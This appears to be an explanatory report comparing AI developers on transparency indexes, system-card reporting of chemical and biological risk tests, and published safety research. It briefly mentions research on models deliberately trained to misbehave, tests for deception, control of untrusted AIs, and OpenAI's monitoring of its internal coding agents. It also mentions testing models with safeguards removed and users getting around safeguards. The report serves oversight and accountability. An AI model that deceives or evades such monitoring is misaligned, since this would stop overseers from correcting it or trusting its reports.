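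- Meta had said that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how reviewers and automated systems caught misuse and when it would warn or ban users. Its card for o3, the model scored in 2025, said much less.

Stricter scoring cannot explain these omissions. But Wan and colleagues offer them only as examples, which don't show how much information developers stopped or started disclosing overall. Another of their examples of regression, Mistral's move from an open-weight model to a closed one, is weaker because it partly reflects which model counted as Mistral's flagship each year.

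Meta, Mistral and OpenAI almost certainly became less open about their flagship models. The evidence that the whole industry did is weaker, and two of the nine companies improved a great deal. The overall decline is smaller than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests.

### How the two indexes compare

The transparency index and the AI Safety Index have eight companies in common. This table ranks them only against each other.

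| Company | Transparency index, Dec 2025 | Rank | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Rank | Information Sharing grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | B- |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | D- |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | D- |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | D |

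The two rankings are more similar than OpenAI's second-to-last place in the transparency index suggests. That place was among the six companies scored every year, two of which, AI21 Labs and Amazon, are not in the Safety Index. Among the other four, Meta is last in both indexes, and OpenAI and Google swap places. Across all eight companies that the indexes share, the rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is only a rough measure because there are so few companies, and the two indexes collected their evidence about a year apart.

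The real disagreements come from what each index counts. DeepSeek is the clearest example. It finished three points behind OpenAI in the transparency index but far behind in the Safety Index. On the 30 transparency indicators that cover how a developer acquires its training data, the properties of that data, computing power and basic facts about the model, DeepSeek scored ten points and OpenAI scored one. On the 17 that cover risks, mitigations and monitoring after release, OpenAI scored twelve and DeepSeek scored two. The first group has little effect on the Safety Index, where reviewers grade risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling very powerful AI.

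Google and OpenAI rank in opposite order on the two indexes for similar reasons. Google scored four points for disclosing how it acquires data, compared with OpenAI's one, and disclosed more about access and release. OpenAI published more about risks and mitigations, which matter more to the Safety Index's reviewers.

Anthropic scores highest in both indexes among the companies they share, but its position looks much weaker in the full transparency table. It got the top grade for Information Sharing but fewer than half the points in the transparency index, 20 fewer than AI21 Labs. It got only three of the 34 upstream points, which accounts for 31 of the 54 points it missed. None of the ten Information Sharing indicators is directly about training data or computing power. They do cover behaviour documents, where Anthropic does better, and it also got all four of the transparency index's points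 for behaviour policy.

Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute's survey but filed no report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025, although it had filed one in 2024. The index team wrote the 2025 report instead.

Anthropic's missing report probably explains only a small part of its score. The company engaged extensively with the team after receiving its draft scores, and could have supplied more information then. Instead, it replied on 27 indicators that the information was proprietary, and added that naming the sources of its licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". OpenAI filed a report but still earned no more than three upstream points. Anthropic earned every point that OpenAI did except two, which were for the terms of a bug bounty programme and a policy on deleting user data.

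Other companies also cooperated with one group but not the other. DeepSeek ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey but engaged with the transparency team about its draft scores. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, answered the institute's survey but had not replied to the transparency team.

### Can a company score well while saying little about severe risks?

Risks and mitigations account for ten of the index's 100 points, so a company that won none of them could still score 90. IBM won nine, but it would still have come first, with 86, if it had won none. Writer won four and came second overall, 37 points ahead of OpenAI, which won seven.

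Readers also can't tell much from a point for risk evaluation about which risks the company tested for. IBM won all five points in the risk category. The results it quoted came from a benchmark called ATTAQ, on which an earlier version of its model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in seven categories: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. ATTAQ has no separate categories for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. A developer that publishes extensive tests of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon earns the same single point for risk evaluation as IBM.

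In IBM's defence, the model whose cost it published has 8 billion parameters and cost about $10 million, so it is less likely than a frontier model to give dangerous expert help. The index is not presented as a measure of safety. As Exame points out, a model can perform well while its developer discloses little, and vice versa. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that outsiders can find out how the company built its model, but it does not show that IBM has studied severe risks more thoroughly than Anthropic or OpenAI.

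Companies with high total scores mostly do well on risks and mitigations too. The biggest exceptions are Writer, which drops from second to sixth when only those ten points count, and OpenAI, which rises from seventh to joint second with Anthropic. Google drops from fifth to seventh, behind AI21 Labs, Amazon and Writer. This is consistent with the Safety Index reviewers' complaint about Google's model cards.

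## What must a system card say for outsiders to judge the safety tests?

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the model gives "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and said it was uncertain about part of that judgement. To check a claim like this, a reader needs to know eight things about the tests behind it:

- the threat: who the attackers are, how skilled they are and what they want to make
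- the test items: how many questions or tasks there were and in what format, preferably with a sample
- the elicitation: which prompts, tools, computing time and number of attempts the model had
- the human baseline: how well experts or novices did on the same test
- the threshold: which score would have counted as dangerous, and whether the developer chose it before the test
- the uncertainty: the margin of error and the number of runs
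- the version: whether the developer tested the model it released, and whether the safeguards were on
- the checker: who outside the company examined the result

### How one score can support opposite conclusions

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer gives its model 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. The model gets 110 right, or 55%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. On the same questions, expert virologists average 65% and novices with internet access average 45%.

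If the developer decided beforehand that a model scoring below the experts cannot replace one, a score of 55% is evidence that the model falls short of the dangerous level. But if the developer is worried about novices, the score to beat is 45%. A model that scores 55% can give novices better answers to these problems than they could find online, so the developer can't rule out that it would help them significantly.

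How testers elicit answers can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose they left the safeguards on, and the model refused to answer 40 of the 200 questions. They marked the refusals as wrong. The model got 110 of the other 160 right, or 69%. If it would do equally well on the 40 it refused, anyone who got around the safeguards would have a model that outscores the experts.

| How the testers got 55% | Threshold: experts' 65% | Threshold: novices' 45% |
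|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off, no refusals, good tools | Evidence against a dangerous ability | Cannot rule out significant help |
| Safeguards on, 40 refusals marked wrong | Cannot rule out a dangerous ability | Cannot rule out significant help |

If a card gives only the score and the words "below expert level", the reader can't tell whether the result belongs in the top left cell or the bottom left. A developer that picks the threshold after seeing the score can pick one that gives the answer it wants.

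### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard that covers all of these points. They consulted 23 experts, including some from frontier AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
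|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attackers and weapons the test concerns |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there were and how graders scored the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used and which safeguards were on |
| Performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the test and how the testers recruited them |
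| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only its stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no single test has to meet all 28.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for the criteria. Their sample threat is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Practical laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant.

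In the sample threshold, a score below 60%, the average for novices, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. For the same reason, a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has those skills, and calls for more testing.

STREAM has more criteria for grading than for anything else because grading can go wrong in many ways. Experts may disagree about a written answer, and an answer key may contain mistakes. Developers often use another AI model as the grader, and researchers have found that these graders favour models from their own family. STREAM therefore includes a criterion on whether anyone compared the automated grades with human ones.

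The standard requires companies to report the information themselves. If a company leaves out a human baseline because the benchmark's creators published it elsewhere, the company gets no credit. A company can, however, withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that party's statement about them.

### STREAM applied to three reports

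*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed then available.

Even so, the reports left out a lot. The Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. But 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, fully or partly, by at least one of the three reports, so each developer could have improved its report by copying the others.

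None of the three reports gave a sample question, fully described how testers elicited the model's abilities, or stated concretely what would have overturned its conclusions. One of Anthropic's tests was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

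The format of that virology test also affected how the models compared. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the nonprofit that created the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's results had suggested no progress, probably because the easier version could no longer distinguish the two models.

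Three reports from one season can't show how developers report now, and Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed. They accepted that other readers might score some criteria differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

### Do the results support the claims?

A card's conclusions can be wrong even if it reports its tests in full. Zach Stein-Perlman looked for such errors on AI Safety Claims, the website he announced in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. He compared the claims in each company's latest model card with the evidence it gave. He found no justification, for example, for OpenAI's claim that its models did not meaningfully help novices create biological threats.

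In June 2025 he wrote in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often reported results that looked strong, then called the models safe without explaining why such results indicated safety. He also thought the companies were getting less out of their models than attackers could, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge how much less. This is one person's reading, and it predates the 2026 cards.

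*From Claim to Check*, a more systematic audit, reached a similar result. It examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found that a reader could validate 21% of them, or about 13, using only the information released with each claim. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to what the testers had used. The audit is a proof of concept with its own six-part scoring scheme, so the exact percentage matters less than the reasons claims could not be validated.

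In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman noted that within about three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had stopped denying that their best models had dangerous biological abilities. The companies now said the models might have these abilities, but that filters would block harmful answers and security would stop extremists from stealing the weights.

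Anthropic's 2026 documents follow this pattern. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 (known weapons) and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. CB-2 (novel weapons) remains in dispute. *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, places Mythos 5 below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Readers of system cards have to check the safeguards as well as the model's abilities. The safeguards are harder to check, since in 2025 the Stanford team found no company that let outsiders reproduce its safeguard tests.

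### The system cards of 2026

The Future of Life Institute compared developers' system cards for its July 2026 index. This table shows the comparison for chemical and biological weapons. xAI's card dates from November 2025 and the other four from 2026.

| Developer and model | Conclusion | Comparison with people | Elicitation | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs strong safeguards; below CB-2 | Expert scores | Extended reasoning, tools, a version that does not refuse | None listed |
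| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | "High" ability, below "Critical" | PhD-level experts on two tests | Several attempts, tools, a version that refuses less | SecureBio, US government |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below its alert threshold | Information available on the web | Deep Think mode, series of questions | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, across several risks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | None listed | Up to ten answers per task, tools, a version that refuses less | SecureBio and three other organisations |
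| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No risk level given | Human baselines | Safeguards removed | None named |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published no details of biological or chemical tests for their flagship models.

OpenAI gave readers the most numbers. One test had 108 short-answer questions, which 19 people with PhDs also answered. Another had three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave it to 12 people with PhDs and reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. GPT-5.5 exceeded the baselines on some tests of knowledge, but on the tests most relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" level, it stayed under thresholds that OpenAI had set in advance. Readers can see how OpenAI reached its conclusion, even if they disagree with the thresholds.

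Anthropic relied more on expert judgement. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts questioned Opus 4.7 and found that it was good at combining published work but weak at tasks that needed a new approach. Such judgements may be a better guide to real danger than a quiz score, but they are harder to check because no one can reproduce the experts' impressions. The institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

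Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for more details of the tests. STREAM's rule is that everything must be in one document, so the card would earn no credit for most of its elicitation methods. Google DeepMind also changed the model after the last round of safety tests, though it described the changes.

Meta ran its most sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools and treated the results as a lower bound on what Muse Spark can do. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each released the version they had tested.

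The number of attempts makes it risky to compare scores between cards. In hacking exercises, OpenAI counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked. Anthropic's scores on some cyber tests were for a single attempt, and Meta reported results for anything from one attempt to 30. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will, if its attempts are independent, succeed at least once in 12 tries with probability

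1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

and at least once in 30 tries with probability 0.96. The same model could therefore appear in three cards with scores of 10%, 72% and 96%.

The institute's comparison does not cover the margin of error or sample questions, two of the eight items, so it can't show whether developers have fixed the omissions that Reed and colleagues found.

### What the index's reviewers found missing

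The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. They credited the top three with structured elicitation, such as testing versions of a model that do not refuse requests. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for deception and for the ability to do AI research. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's work. xAI had published no data on whether Grok could speed up AI research, and its elicitation was weak.

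No company had run an uplift trial with human participants on the flagship model that the index assessed. In these trials, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. This measures directly how much the model helps, while a benchmark gives only indirect evidence. Anthropic had run two on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with PhDs had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its system card for GPT-5.

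The nearest equivalent for Google was a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Novices did physical laboratory work using either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the internet alone. Trials like this are slow, so the developer may have released a stronger model by the time the results arrive.

The institute also found no mention of an independent review of the developer's own tests for any of the nine flagship models. In such a review, an outsider would check whether the developer ran its tests properly and interpreted them correctly. In outside testing, by contrast, a group such as the UK's AI Security Institute gets access to a model and runs its own experiments.

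Outside testing was more common, but the companies kept control of much of it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said they had the final say over what their cards include about outsiders' findings. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results from tests done before a release, but afterwards they can test the public model and publish freely. Both companies offer to pay testers and say payment never depends on the findings. OpenAI's testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access.

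The timing of outside tests also matters, because a company's staff may use a model widely before the public can. OpenAI said that outsiders finished their tests after broad internal use had begun. The institute's summary says only OpenAI disclosed this timing, but the institute's evidence sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use.

### A closer look at one claim

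Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, was below the CB-2 threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agrees that this is likely given the public evidence, but finds that evidence thin. Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

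The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in a test of RNA sequence design. The model could use one million tokens, which cost about $50 at a related model's price. Human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that scientists with these skills earn $150 to $250 an hour, which puts the human effort at $300 to $750. They concluded that people had two to ten times the model's resources, although these prices alone would give 6 to 15 times.

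Money is a crude way to compare human and machine effort. Anthropic could show whether the token limit affected the model's score by reporting how the score changes as the token budget grows. If the score stops rising before one million tokens, the limit made no difference.

Even careful developers make mistakes when reporting details such as token limits. Six days after publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected a passage that had given "a 1M token limit", when the model had been tested with no limit. The error could have led readers of the first version to suspect, wrongly, that the limit had kept the model from showing its full capabilities.

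The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to study other risks, such as those from autonomous AI. Readers can't repeat a test whose conclusion rests on expert opinion, so independent review of the unpublished evidence is more useful than a longer description.

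### Late and missing cards

In 2025 four developers released major models without a full safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card on 16 April. Google said it considered the first release experimental. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on 27 June, three months after the first release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April and never published a technical report for it. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July but did not publish a model card until 20 August. In the meantime, its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders had no results to examine.

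Google's explanation is weak, because calling a release experimental does not make it harder to misuse. OpenAI had a better argument, that a second full report may add little if the new model is clearly less capable than one the company has already tested. But outsiders then have to trust the company's own view of which models are less capable, and that is one of the things a card is meant to show.

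Missing information about Llama 4 also matters because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, a developer often can't reverse the release of open weights. A report that arrives afterwards comes too late to affect the decision to release them. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model.

### The case against fuller cards

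A long and well-organised card can make weak tests look rigorous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a system for collecting published test results and measuring how completely developers report them. It warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as proof of good testing. McCaslin and colleagues concede the same problem with the STREAM reporting standard. A developer could satisfy it by asking its model 20 easy questions and describing them perfectly.

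Length seems to be a poor guide to quality. Meta's report on Muse Spark has about 19 pages on chemical and biological risks, compared with about 8 in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, yet Meta received the lower grade for Risk Assessment. This is only weak evidence, because the grade also covers other risks.

This objection is a reason to read completeness scores cautiously, but a poor reason to publish less. An expert can dismiss a test of 20 easy questions only if the developer discloses those details. Readers without the time or training to look past the completeness score, including many customers and officials, are more likely to be misled.

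Another objection is that full disclosure can do harm. A detailed account of how testers got dangerous answers out of a model could help an attacker do the same. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

Both problems apply to only part of what a card should contain. The number of questions, the margin of error and the experts' average score would barely help an attacker. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single sample question is far less likely to spoil a test than publishing all of it, and that developers can black out the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats.

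Elicitation is difficult to disclose because the details readers need to judge the test may also be the most useful to an attacker or a competitor. STREAM proposes showing those details to an independent party that reports publicly on what it saw. Anthropic's safety framework now provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and SecureBio has written about a recent review. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want outside reviews for every major model release.

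## How much safety research does each developer publish, and what do the counts miss?

The Future of Life Institute credits the nine developers in its AI Safety Index with 127 pieces of research relevant to extreme risks, published between January 2023 and May 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 114 of them.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
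| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Future of Life Institute includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm, whether from people misusing AI or from models acting against their makers' intentions. Qualifying topics include:

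- mechanistic interpretability: working out what a model is computing by studying its internal parts
- scalable oversight: supervising a model on tasks that people can't easily check
- unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model
- model organisms: models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities or of alignment

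The count excludes research aimed at making models more capable, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and model cards. The tests a developer reports in a model card therefore don't add to its count, however thorough they are.

Anthropic leads because of 2025, when it published 20 pieces, more than the other two developers in the top three combined. Without that year, Google DeepMind would lead 31 to 26. Google DeepMind published almost twice as much as Anthropic in 2023, and the top three were within one paper of each other in 2024.

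### The scorecard behind the count

The institute took most of its list from AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman launched on 30 April 2024 and ran alone. His list of research stops in July 2025, two months before he last updated the site. The institute's staff added later work and entries for xAI and the Chinese and European companies. Different people therefore chose the entries before and after the summer of 2025, which could affect the trend.

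Stein-Perlman collected the papers to help him score companies on "boosting safety research", one of seven categories on his scorecard. The category counted for 14% of a company's total. AI Lab Watch (2025) asks companies to research extreme risks, publish that research so that competitors can use it, mentor outside researchers, and give them deep access to models.

| Company | Boosting safety research, July 2025 | Total score |
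|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 56% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 37% | 17% |
| Meta | 28% | 5% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 8% | 1% |
| xAI | 0% | 3% |

Every company except xAI scored higher for publishing research than in any other category on this scorecard, so a rating based on research alone would have given most of them higher scores. Meta got about 4 of its 5 percentage points from research (14% of 28 is 3.9).

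Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. When he announced the rebuilt scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked what a score of 50% meant. He kept the numbers because he thought more cautious alternatives would tell readers less.

Companies could also influence their scores by replying to him. According to his post *questions for labs*, he raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 on the original scorecard after one of its employees sent corrections. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then.

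### Three other counts

Other researchers have counted safety publications for different purposes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) was meant to find approaches that companies were neglecting, so that governments and charities could fund them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared companies with universities. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Lennart Finke, 2026) estimated the share of each company's publications that concerned safety.

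| | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Jan 2022 – July 2024 | Jan 2020 – March 2025 | 2016–2025 for OpenAI, later starts for the others |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Definition of safety | Technical work on building AI unlikely to cause large-scale harm | Technical or policy work on making AI safer or more reliable, before or after release | A language model's judgement of each title |
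| Places searched | Company websites and a preprint server | A research database, plus Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites | Two company blogs and Google DeepMind's index of papers |
| Result | 80 papers | 383 company papers, 795 university papers | Safety share falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI |

### What counts as safety

Delaney and colleagues found about 2.6 papers a month from the three companies they studied. The Future of Life Institute used a similar definition and found about 2.8 a month from the same companies over a later period. Strauss and colleagues found about 6 a month, but they included two more companies and also counted work on bias, reliability and the effects of AI products already in use.

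Even a narrow definition of safety research is open to dispute. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers into nine approaches and found none on two others.

| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (training models on people's judgements, including of answers that are hard to judge) | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
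| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (for example, systems with formal proofs of how they will behave) | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 |

Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Classifying it as product development would cut the list by 39%. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

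Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, because they thought commercial or regulatory incentives for this research were unlikely to strengthen. That forecast now looks doubtful for model organisms, since by 2026 Anthropic was offering outside researchers mentoring on them. It was also offering mentoring on AI control, on which Delaney and colleagues had found no papers.

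Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI and used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability, or about 12%. One of their tables gives a total of 8,261 for "all generative AI", which is exactly 1,178 fewer, so that row probably leaves out the safety papers. If so, safety made up 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

### Where the researchers looked

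Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had one of Google's Gemini models classify each title as safety, capabilities or other, then estimated how the share of safety work changed over time. That share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

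A reader objected that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. The reader listed 15 examples, though one was a set of announcements rather than research. Finke replied that he would need to make a second version that included the blog.

The omission could have a large effect. If half of Anthropic's 86 posts were about safety, adding the other 14 examples would raise the share from 50% to 57% (57 of 100 posts). Many of the missing posts date from 2025, so including them would most raise the end of the curve, where Finke saw the decline.

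Safety research may still have fallen as a share of Anthropic's publications. The institute's count of Anthropic's safety research rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025, but the company's other publications may have grown faster. Finke himself suggested that people working on capabilities and products such as Claude Code might simply have become more vocal.

Google DeepMind also publishes some of its thinking in forum posts, which a search of its index of papers could easily miss. In December 2025, for example, its interpretability team announced on LessWrong that it had decided to spend less effort on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and more on methods with practical uses.

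Google DeepMind's safety share is especially hard to compare with the others'. The company lists many papers on science and other subjects unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers the share. A post on a company's front page also has to meet a different standard from an entry in an index of papers. Finke therefore advised readers to discount the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two.

Another reader pointed out that companies publish little of their research on making frontier models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate what share of a company's research on frontier models is about safety.

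### How to divide the credit

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so a ranking also depends on the method used to divide credit. Strauss and colleagues split each paper in proportion to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper in full if its first author listed one of the three companies as an affiliation, or if one of those companies published it on its website.

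Suppose that two OpenAI employees and two academics write a paper on hallucinations in medical advice. The first author is an academic, and OpenAI does not post the paper on its website. The four counts would treat it like this:

- The Future of Life Institute would exclude it, because it is about hallucinations.
- Delaney and colleagues would exclude it, because of the first author.
- Strauss and colleagues would give OpenAI half a paper.
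- Finke would miss it, because it is not on OpenAI's blog.

The counting rule could reverse a ranking. A company with ten papers, each written half by outsiders, would get credit for five under the proportional rule and fall behind a company with six papers written entirely by its own staff. Proportional credit measures a company's own work more fairly, but it penalises collaboration with outsiders, which AI Lab Watch rewards.

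### The gap in research on deployed systems

Most of the companies' safety research concerns models before release. Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing, while their work on bias declined. They also searched titles and abstracts for topics that matter once people are using a system: persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, disclosures, and business liabilities such as copyright infringement and hallucinations. They found that 4% of company papers covered any of these topics, compared with 6% of university papers.

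Laboratory tests can miss problems that arise in use. A model's answers vary with the user's prompts and with the software around it. A business that builds a product on a developer's model may not use the filters in the developer's own app. Researchers have published almost nothing on how many businesses use these filters or how well the filters work. Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot companion, may appear only after months of use.

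Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies have an incentive not to publish findings that could hurt sales or attract lawsuits, and outside researchers lack the conversation records, safety incident reports and internal monitoring results that developers hold. Anthropic has a tool, Clio, for studying conversations while protecting privacy, but in 2025 it covered people using Anthropic's own app and left out businesses that connect to its models directly.

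Academics have no product to protect, yet they were only slightly more likely to study these topics, which suggests that access to data matters a lot. Strauss and colleagues propose giving outside researchers structured access to usage records and legally protecting the companies that provide it.

The 4% figure is approximate. A keyword search misses papers that use different words, 92 papers in the dataset had no abstract to search, and the data end in March 2025. Companies also publish some evidence about deployed systems in other forms, such as OpenAI's reports on malicious use. But those reports cover deliberate misuse, and Strauss and colleagues are equally worried about harm from ordinary commercial use.

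A company that filled this gap might not move up in the Future of Life Institute's count, which covers only extreme risks.

### Quality, effort and unpublished work

Each count gives a minor paper the same weight as a major discovery. Citations give some idea of how much other researchers use a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six American universities in the study. Across all research on generative AI, company papers averaged about 78 citations and university papers about 22.

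Other researchers clearly read this work, but citation counts are a poor measure of whether it makes AI safer. Older papers have had more time to be cited, and a paper describing a popular model may get many citations for reasons unrelated to safety.

Experts also disagree about which research is useful. One of the index's reviewers argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", meaning that finding a dangerous tendency inside a model does not remove it. Interpretability was the second most common approach in the 2024 survey, so a reviewer with this view would discount a large part of what companies publish.

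Publication counts also don't measure how many people work on safety. Z.ai has no papers in the count, but it told the institute that it has a safety team with at least ten technical staff. The team works on immediate problems, such as stopping users from getting around a model's safeguards, and this work may never lead to a paper. Companies also keep some research private for security or commercial reasons.

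Publication counts don't show whether a company uses the safety methods it publishes, and they miss methods it uses without publishing a paper. The institute therefore has a separate indicator for monitoring and control inside the company, where it credits research only if the company says whether it uses the method or plans to. OpenAI, for example, has described how it uses a powerful model to review the full activity of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and to alert staff to suspicious actions. This description is more direct evidence about OpenAI's own safety than a paper proposing the same technique would be.

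Releasing code and data also adds little to a developer's count. Stein-Perlman's collection includes tools, model weights, transcripts and datasets, but companies almost always release these as part of a paper. A paper with software that dozens of laboratories adopt therefore counts the same as one without software.

### Support for outside researchers

Developers can also contribute to safety research by helping others do it. The institute looked for mentoring, funding, and access to models beyond what ordinary customers get.

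| Company | Mentoring | Funding | Deeper access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Funded four-month fellowship; MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits for using its models | A very limited number of pre-release testers |
| OpenAI | MATS | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project; up to $1,000 in credits | Trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | MATS | A fund paying out $5–15 million a year | Possible for recipients of the fund |
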